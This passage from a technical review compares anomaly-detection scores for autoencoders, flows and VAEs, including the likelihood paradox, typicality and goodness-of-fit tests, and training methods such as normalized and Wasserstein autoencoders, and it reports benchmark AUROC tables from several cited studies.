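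| Score | CIFAR-10, average of 11 tests | CIFAR-10 against one adversarial attack | TinyImageNet, average of 10 tests | TinyImageNet against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the shell | 0.795 | 0.511 | 0.887 | 0.975 |
| Flow reconstruction error | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.799 | 0.467 |
| Penalised reconstruction error | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.974 | 0.956 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.662 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.149 |

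The combined score never performs much worse than the better of its two parts, which is good evidence that the parts fail on different images. It's weaker evidence about autoencoders, because their reconstruction error comes from discarded information rather than rounding. Osada and colleagues also chose the penalty strength empirically, using different values for different datasets. They acknowledge that the method would struggle with an anomaly that lies on the surface of normal data and has a typical latent code.

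### Density depends on coordinates

A two-sided test changes the ranking because it measures density in different coordinates. When a 16-dimensional standard Gaussian is described by distance r from the mean and a set of angles, the density over r is proportional to r¹⁵ exp(−r²/2). This density is highest at r ≈ 3.87 and zero at the mean, where the density in ordinary coordinates is highest.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that whether an input is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates a detector receives, because an invertible change of coordinates loses no information. Such a change alters density, raising it where it squeezes points together and lowering it where it spreads them apart. Density-based detectors therefore violate this principle even when they have the exact density.

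Their strongest case extends the conversion to percentiles from a single Gaussian variable to almost any distribution, by replacing each coordinate with its percentile given the coordinates before it. The density is then the same everywhere, so a density threshold fails. A typicality test fails too, because every point has exactly the average log density. They also show how to change a single dimension to get coordinates in which each point has whatever density one chooses, including densities that reverse the original ranking.

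The volume term in an autoencoder's log density removes its dependence on the choice of latent code, but the density still depends on how the inputs are expressed, so the objection applies to the full log density too.

A designer who works with pixels has reasons to reject the principle, but the choice of coordinates carries an assumption about anomalies. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) state that ranking inputs by low density of normal data is optimal if anomalies are spread evenly in the chosen coordinates. They suspect that suitable coordinates always exist. But finding them requires knowing how the anomalies are distributed, which the designer doesn't know, so choosing coordinates amounts to guessing where anomalies will fall.

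### The likelihood paradox

In images, that guess often fails. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the likelihood of SVHN house numbers. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model's density for a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical photograph. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing averaged 2.958 on clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

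They found the same pattern with VAEs and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. The effect is not symmetric, because a flow trained on house numbers gives photographs lower likelihood. In the CIFAR-10 flow, house numbers had slightly lower latent density than photographs, but the volume term raised their total likelihood above that of photographs. Flows with a constant volume term also gave house numbers higher likelihood, so making that term constant does not fix the problem.

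A combined score has the same problem if both its parts favour simple images. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, reconstruction error and a VAE's prior both failed on this pair of datasets, so adding two such scores is unlikely to give a good detector.

#### Entropy

The difference in average log density between normal data P and anomalies Q, under a model p, is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

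where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on this decomposition. If the model is perfect, the second term is zero and the first is positive, but the total is still negative when anomalies have much lower entropy than normal data. The anomalies in the running example whose codes had a standard deviation of 1, against 3 for normal codes, are such a case. The first term is 0.65 and the entropy difference is −1.10, so anomalies have a log density 0.44 higher on average. House numbers play the part of the narrow distribution, since their plain backgrounds make them simpler than photographs.

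As a remedy, Kim and Yoon add random noise to every test image, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. They measure this similarity with features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The noise raises entropy, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992. However, the similarity measure alone reached 0.995, and a version that gave the flow only noise instead of the image reached 0.994. Nearly all the detection in this test therefore comes from the pretrained features. In a separate test with artificially weakened similarity values, the method had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for similarity alone, so the flow can contribute something when the features are poor.

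#### Goodness-of-fit tests

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use the flow's code without computing a likelihood. If an image is normal, the 3,072 numbers in its code should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One test checks whether their distribution is Gaussian, and another looks for repeating patterns that independent draws would not show. The method converts each result to its percentile on held-out normal images and takes the larger. This is the either-score-too-high rule, which needs no anomalies to calibrate and lets the designer fix the false-alarm rate. It also did better than fitting a density to the test results, with an AUROC of 0.946 against 0.915 on house numbers.

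| Normal data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Typicality | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

A typicality score fixes the worst failures of likelihood, but it does worse than chance at detecting CelebA portraits as anomalies with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihoods of the two datasets overlap, and those of the portraits are more tightly grouped, so the portraits score as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues noted in 2019 that their typicality test fails when the anomalies' typical set lies inside the model's.

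The goodness-of-fit test raises false alarms on normal photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow maps those backgrounds to values that are not Gaussian. It also needs thousands of values per image. A 16-number code would give each test only 16 values, enough to detect only large departures from a Gaussian, so the method does not transfer easily to an ordinary autoencoder.

#### Densities over features

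Järve and colleagues tested whether the paradox comes from working with pixels. They fitted a diffusion model, which learns a density by learning to remove noise, to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier. The table gives average AUROCs for OOD datasets that resemble the normal data (near) and for those that do not (far).

| Score on the features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
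|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian with no correlations | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

The diffusion density is competitive on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it does little better than chance on near anomalies and worse than a very crude Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes.

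Undertraining may not be the whole explanation, because a better fit to normal data can make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fits a Gaussian mixture to classifier features of ImageNet photographs, then worsens the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. OOD detection improves steadily as the fit gets worse. The paper also describes a case where the model that fits normal data exactly has mean 0, but the model with the best AUROC has its mean at minus infinity. This happens whenever anomalies lie on one side of the normal data. If normal values have mean 0, anomalies have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, scoring by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model with its mean far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, and reaches 0.921.

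Likelihood detects anomalies better in data with few dimensions. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* applies flow likelihood to 47 tabular datasets and reports an average AUROC of 0.858, ahead of 13 other detectors. It attributes the difference from images to lower dimension, with most of the datasets having under 100 features, and to weaker correlations between features. The latent codes of many autoencoders also have few dimensions, though not necessarily weak correlations. However, the paper's criterion for counterintuitive behavior is lenient. It counts a failure only when most of the other detectors beat the flow and each of those does so by a clear margin, so a single narrow win is enough to rule out a failure. On one dataset, the flow had an AUROC below 0.5 and still did not count as a failure.

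#### Codes on a sphere

Long codes drawn from a Gaussian lie near a shell, and any two are nearly perpendicular. Almost all pairs of normal codes are therefore about equally far apart, so the distances between them carry little information. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the VAE's KL term using a distance and angles, which makes it possible to pull all normal codes towards one point on the sphere. It scores an input by the average distance from its code to the three nearest training codes.

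On images from a Mars rover, the new detector has an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.664 for an ordinary VAE with the same score. On galaxy images, where the anomalies are galaxies that nearly all volunteers called odd, the new detector has an AUROC of 0.789 and the ordinary VAE 0.741. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the new detector still accepts 62% of the Mars anomalies and 80% of the odd galaxies, slightly worse than the ordinary VAE's 77% on the galaxies.

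### Choosing a detector without anomalies

Normal data can expose some of these misses. If codes drawn from the fitted density decode to blurred outputs or mixtures of two classes, the region K extends beyond normal data. Held-out normal inputs also show how far codes usually lie from the mean, which is enough to set up a two-sided test. But neither check can show whether future anomalies will have central codes, lower entropy than normal data, or defects too small to noticeably change the total error.

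Bouman and Heskes doubt that one can tell from normal data alone whether a network will fail, and add that the same network may detect some anomalies while missing others entirely. Published comparisons often avoid this problem by using labelled anomalies to choose settings. The tabular study of flow likelihood, for example, used the settings that maximised each detector's average AUROC over the benchmark, which requires labels. Kim and Yoon suggest adjusting the amount of noise if practitioners can guess from experience whether anomalies will be simpler or more complex than normal data.

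Their results show how much depends on that guess. With one flow trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.026 against house numbers and 0.635 against portraits, while the distance of the code from the shell has AUROCs of 0.934 and 0.378. Someone who tested both scores on house numbers would choose the distance, which does worse than chance on portraits.

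## Training autoencoders to keep anomalies apart

Ordinary training does not control how well the decoder reconstructs an anomaly or where the encoder places it in the latent space. A designer can change the training to control one of these, instead of combining two scores that each miss some anomalies.

### Reconstruction error as an energy

Yoon and colleagues turn an autoencoder into a probability model, which they call the normalized autoencoder. If ℓ(x) is the reconstruction error of an input x, the model's density is

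p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a constant called the temperature and Ω is the integral of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all inputs. A function used in this way is called an energy. Training maximises the density of the normal data, which requires low error on normal inputs and a small Ω, and Ω is small only if the error is high nearly everywhere else. Computing Ω is infeasible, but its gradient requires only samples from the model. Each training step lowers the error on a batch of normal inputs and raises it on a batch of samples drawn from p. If the network reconstructs some anomaly well, p is high there, so the sampler should eventually produce it and training will then raise its error.

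The running example shows what this does for B = (30, 0), which a plain linear autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalized autoencoder whose decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix is a Gaussian model, and that with enough code dimensions its best fit has exactly the covariance of the data. With T = 0.02, one code dimension is enough here. A best-fitting network returns (29x₁/30, 0) instead of (x₁, 0), and its squared error is

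(x₁/30)² + x₂² = 0.01 · (x₁²/9 + x₂²/0.01)

This error is the example's likelihood score times a constant. It is now 1 for B, compared with 0.02 for the ordinary point (3, 0.1) and 25 for A = (0, 5). Shrinking x₁ by a thirtieth makes the error depend on the code, so a separate latent term would add nothing.

Sampling is the hard part for real networks. The sampler starts from an image and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the error, adding random noise each time. It takes only a few dozen steps, so the samples depend heavily on the starting point. A sampler that starts from normal images rarely reaches a low-error region far from them. Yoon and colleagues instead first run the same procedure in the latent space to find codes whose decoded images reconstruct well, then continue from those images in pixel space. Bouman and Heskes advise designers to search for low-error images far from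 the normal ones after training, whereas Yoon and colleagues search throughout training, and each training step raises the error of the images found.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 1 | the digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| MNIST without 9 | the digit 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| MNIST without one digit | that digit, average of ten tests | 0.677 | 0.955 |
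| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | images of one uniform grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |

The sampler's starting points account for nearly all of the gain in the ten-digit average. A normalized autoencoder whose sampler started from normal images reached an average AUROC of only 0.679. The method also needs a spherical latent space. Without one, the AUROC for the held-out 9 fell from 0.957 to 0.662. The number of latent dimensions still matters. For the held-out 9, the new training raised the AUROC from 0.525 to 0.926 with 32 dimensions but lowered it from 0.825 to 0.723 with eight.

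Yoon and colleagues argue that simple images tend to lie in the decoder's range, so the sampler finds them and training raises their reconstruction error. This would explain why the method detects house numbers as anomalies. In the same comparison, a flow's likelihood scored 0.260 on house numbers.

This training does not constrain the codes. In the linear example, the encoder still ignores x₂, so A keeps the code 0. If the decoder can output only normal-looking images, every anomaly's code decodes to one of them, so suppressing the reconstruction of a 9 could well move its code towards those of normal digits. Yoon and colleagues measured detection performance but did not measure the positions of the codes.

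### The Wasserstein version

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, by the CMS Collaboration, applies the idea to a physics problem on which a plain autoencoder fails. The anomalies are semivisible jets, hypothetical sprays of particles that include undetectable dark matter. The normal data are 47,000 simulated jets from events that produce a top quark and its antiparticle. Eight numbers describe each jet's shape, mass and energy distribution. The plain autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 while the autoencoder kept getting better at reconstructing normal jets. Narrowing the code from six numbers to as few as two didn't help.

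A normalized autoencoder did better at first but was unstable. Its loss is the average error on normal jets minus the average error on samples. Once the error on normal jets stops falling, training can keep reducing the loss by raising the error on samples, and eventually both errors diverge. The collaboration prevented this by using the log cosh of the difference as the loss, which is smallest when the two averages are equal. Around epoch 4,000, however, the AUROC began to fall while the difference stayed near zero. The region of low error had spread beyond the normal data, which can't be detected by comparing the two averages.

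The Wasserstein distance between two samples is the smallest average distance one must move the points of one to turn it into the other. The distance between normal jets and the model's samples rose when the AUROC began to fall, so it can be used to decide when to stop training, without needing any anomalies. The Wasserstein normalized autoencoder minimises this distance directly, passing gradients back through every step of the sampler.

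Its AUROC was highest where the distance was lowest. Over a grid of possible signals, it matched or outperformed every normalized autoencoder the collaboration trained, and retraining from different random weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It performed equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input. An encoder with a wide code doesn't have to give different inputs the same code, so this design could in principle also avoid the blind spot of latent density, though the collaboration didn't examine the codes.

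These results come from one simulated problem with eight input variables. Images would be harder, because the error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from n points in d dimensions shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/d). With the collaboration's batches of 4,096 jets, that factor is 0.35 in eight dimensions and 0.99 in 784, so a batch of this size would barely improve the estimate for MNIST images. The collaboration suggests averaging one-dimensional distances along many directions, which avoids the problem, but hasn't tested this approach.

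### Pushing and pulling

Yamaç and colleagues use artificial anomalies instead of samples from the model. They perturb a normal input x to get x̃, pass x̃ through the autoencoder to get the reconstruction x̂, and add this term to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, α‖x̃ − x‖ − ‖x̂ − x̃‖)

The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input until the distance between the two is at least α times the size of the perturbation. With α = 0, only the first part remains, and the network is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from its input.

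The choice of perturbations determines which anomalies the network learns to reconstruct badly. In the running example, changing the normal point (3, 0) to (3, 5) teaches the network to discard x₂, which it already does. Only perturbations along x₁, such as a change to (30, 0), teach it to reconstruct B badly. Yamaç and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the perturbations reach.

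Nested carving applies the same loss to a second autoencoder trained on the first one's codes. The first decoder turns the second autoencoder's output into an image, and the anomaly score is the reconstruction error of that image. The table gives results on MNIST with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits.

| Training | Code size | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 2 | 0.866 | 0.693 |
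| Reconstruction only | 9 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Denoising | 9 | 0.895 | 0.783 |
| Push and Pull | 9 | 0.897 | 0.792 |
| Push and Pull, nested | 9 | 0.909 | 0.798 |
| Push and Pull, nested, with a sparsity penalty | 9 | 0.928 | 0.808 |

The larger code accounts for almost half of the gain in AUROC. Push and Pull without nesting adds 0.004, no more than the variation between training runs. Nesting without Push and Pull adds nothing, because the second autoencoder can copy its input. The rest of the gain therefore comes from using them together, and its size depends on which digits are normal. When every digit except 1, 3 and 7 was normal, the combination without a sparsity penalty raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.816, but with 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as normal, the increase was only from 0.910 to 0.922. The sparsity penalty helped with 4, 5 and 7 but lowered the AUROC of 0.816 to 0.782, and a designer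 couldn't tell from normal data alone whether to include it.

Photographs provide a stronger test because some of the anomalies were of kinds absent from training. Yamaç and colleagues perturbed sharp photographs with blur, noise, resampling and image compression, then also tested on rain and underwater scenes. For rain, the AUROC was 0.440 with a plain autoencoder and 0.958 with the nested network. For underwater scenes, it was 0.295 and 0.985. On CIFAR-10 with one class as normal, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.690 to 0.717, and the researchers used labelled anomalies to decide which training checkpoint to keep.

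This training makes latent density less reliable because it moves the anomalies' codes towards the normal groups. Yamaç and colleagues therefore warn that a more compact network may provide worse features to a classifier that separates anomalies from normal data.

### Constraining the encoder

A bi-Lipschitz encoder reduces the mapping of anomalies to dense codes directly. A common construction has each layer add a correction g(x) to its input, and limits g so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor c below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

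(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖

With ten such layers and c = 0.5, the distance between two codes is between about 0.001 and 58 times the distance between their inputs. Different inputs therefore always get different codes, but the codes may be very close.

A bi-Lipschitz constraint rules out a narrow code, because its lower bound on distances holds only if the layers keep the input's full dimension. A decoder could then in principle reconstruct every input, including anomalies. Reconstruction error would no longer help detect them, and detection would depend on the density of long codes. The gains that van Amersfoort and colleagues found came from classifiers, which have no decoder. Whether the constraint would improve an autoencoder's combined score remains an open question.

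Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, deliberately do the opposite, imposing only the upper bound on a VAE's encoder. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so two images differ by at most 1 at any pixel. If the encoder stretches the largest coordinate difference by at most M, all codes, normal or anomalous, fit in a box of side M. They set M to 5 for a ten-number code and 10 for a 70-number code. They find that anomalies tend to land in holes, places where the prior density is high but few normal codes lie.

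Their score, the hole indicator, is the standard deviation of log p(x | z) over several codes z drawn from the encoder's Gaussian for an input x. It is large when nearby codes decode to very different images. The table compares its AUROC with that of a plain VAE's likelihood.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain VAE, likelihood | Bounded VAE, hole indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 |
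| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.540 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.611 | 0.918 |

The bound is meant to put anomalies where the prior is high, which makes the fixed prior a worse detector. A density fitted to the normal codes might still find the holes, but the comparison doesn't include such a density. The indicator also needs a decoder that changes abruptly. When Glazunov and Zarras forced the decoder to be smoother, detection got worse. A smoother decoder should instead improve detection by reconstruction error, because an anomaly whose code is close to a normal code has to get a similar output, which leaves a large residual.

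*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* also compresses the latent space on purpose. It starts from the observation that reconstruction error measures abnormality reliably only for inputs whose codes lie in the region of normal codes. It therefore splits the probability that an input is normal into two factors:

P(normal) = P(normal | code in region) · P(code in region)

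The method works on features from a trained classifier instead of pixels. Its encoder is a linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns the features into class probabilities. The usual classification loss therefore pushes normal codes towards vectors with one entry close to 1, and a code's largest entry indicates whether it lies in the region of normal codes. Such a code holds too little information to rebuild the features, so separate decoders undo the linear layer and the softmax. The final score multiplies one latent factor by two reconstruction factors. Each factor is close to zero when its part of the input looks abnormal, so any one of them can flag an input.

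With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data, the complete method had AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.994 on five sets of OOD images. Most of this performance comes from how the method measures the error. OOD images produce shorter feature vectors, which have smaller errors, and dividing the error by the length of the vector raised the AUROC on the hardest of the five sets from 0.075 to 0.981. Replacing the autoregressive density of Abati and colleagues with the compressed code, and adding the latent factor, raised the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.012. The compression also lowered one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%, because it involved removing weight decay to make the classifier's predictions more confident.

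### Costs and the remaining value of a latent term

| Training | Extra cost | Requirements beyond normal data | Anomalies' codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | About 8 hours on one GPU for MNIST | Some OOD images for tuning | Not measured |
| Wasserstein version | Up to ten times slower than the normalized autoencoder | None | Not measured |
| Push and Pull, nested | A perturbed copy of each input and a second training stage | Perturbations chosen for each kind of data | Closer to normal codes |
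| Bi-Lipschitz encoder | Full-size codes | None | Kept apart from normal codes |
| Bounded encoder | Several decoder passes to score each input | None | In the same box as normal codes |
| Maximal compression | A linear layer and two small decoders | A classifier and class labels | More likely to fall among normal codes |

Both normalized autoencoders use sampling only during training, so scoring takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. Scoring does need the decoder, so neither method directly helps a detector that runs only its encoder, such as the hardware stage of ATLAS's GELATO.

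A combined score applied after training can come close to the normalized autoencoder's results. On MNIST with one digit held out, Goodge and colleagues' ARES score reached 0.933 without retraining the network, against 0.955 for the normalized autoencoder. The comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the networks differ and reconstruction error alone scored 0.800 in the ARES experiments but 0.677 in those of Yoon and colleagues. However, retraining offers less benefit to someone who could use a combined score than the improvement over a plain autoencoder suggests.

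Researchers have tested whether a latent term still helps after such training, but only partially and only for nested carving. In Yamaç and colleagues' per-digit experiment, the test on the code caught about 55% of the 1s that the nested network's image error missed, but it added almost nothing for the 8s. That test measures how much the second autoencoder changes a code, not how dense the codes are around it.

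For normalized autoencoders, theory clearly shows whether a separate latent density is needed only in the linear case, where the reconstruction error already contains the latent term. A nonlinear network achieves this only if its sampler finds every region of low error. If the sampler misses one, an anomaly like B could still reconstruct well from an unusual code, and a latent density could catch it. The experiments of Yoon and colleagues and of the CMS Collaboration don't test this, because they score their normalized autoencoders by reconstruction error alone. Testing it would take little computation, since it only requires fitting a density to the codes of an already trained network.
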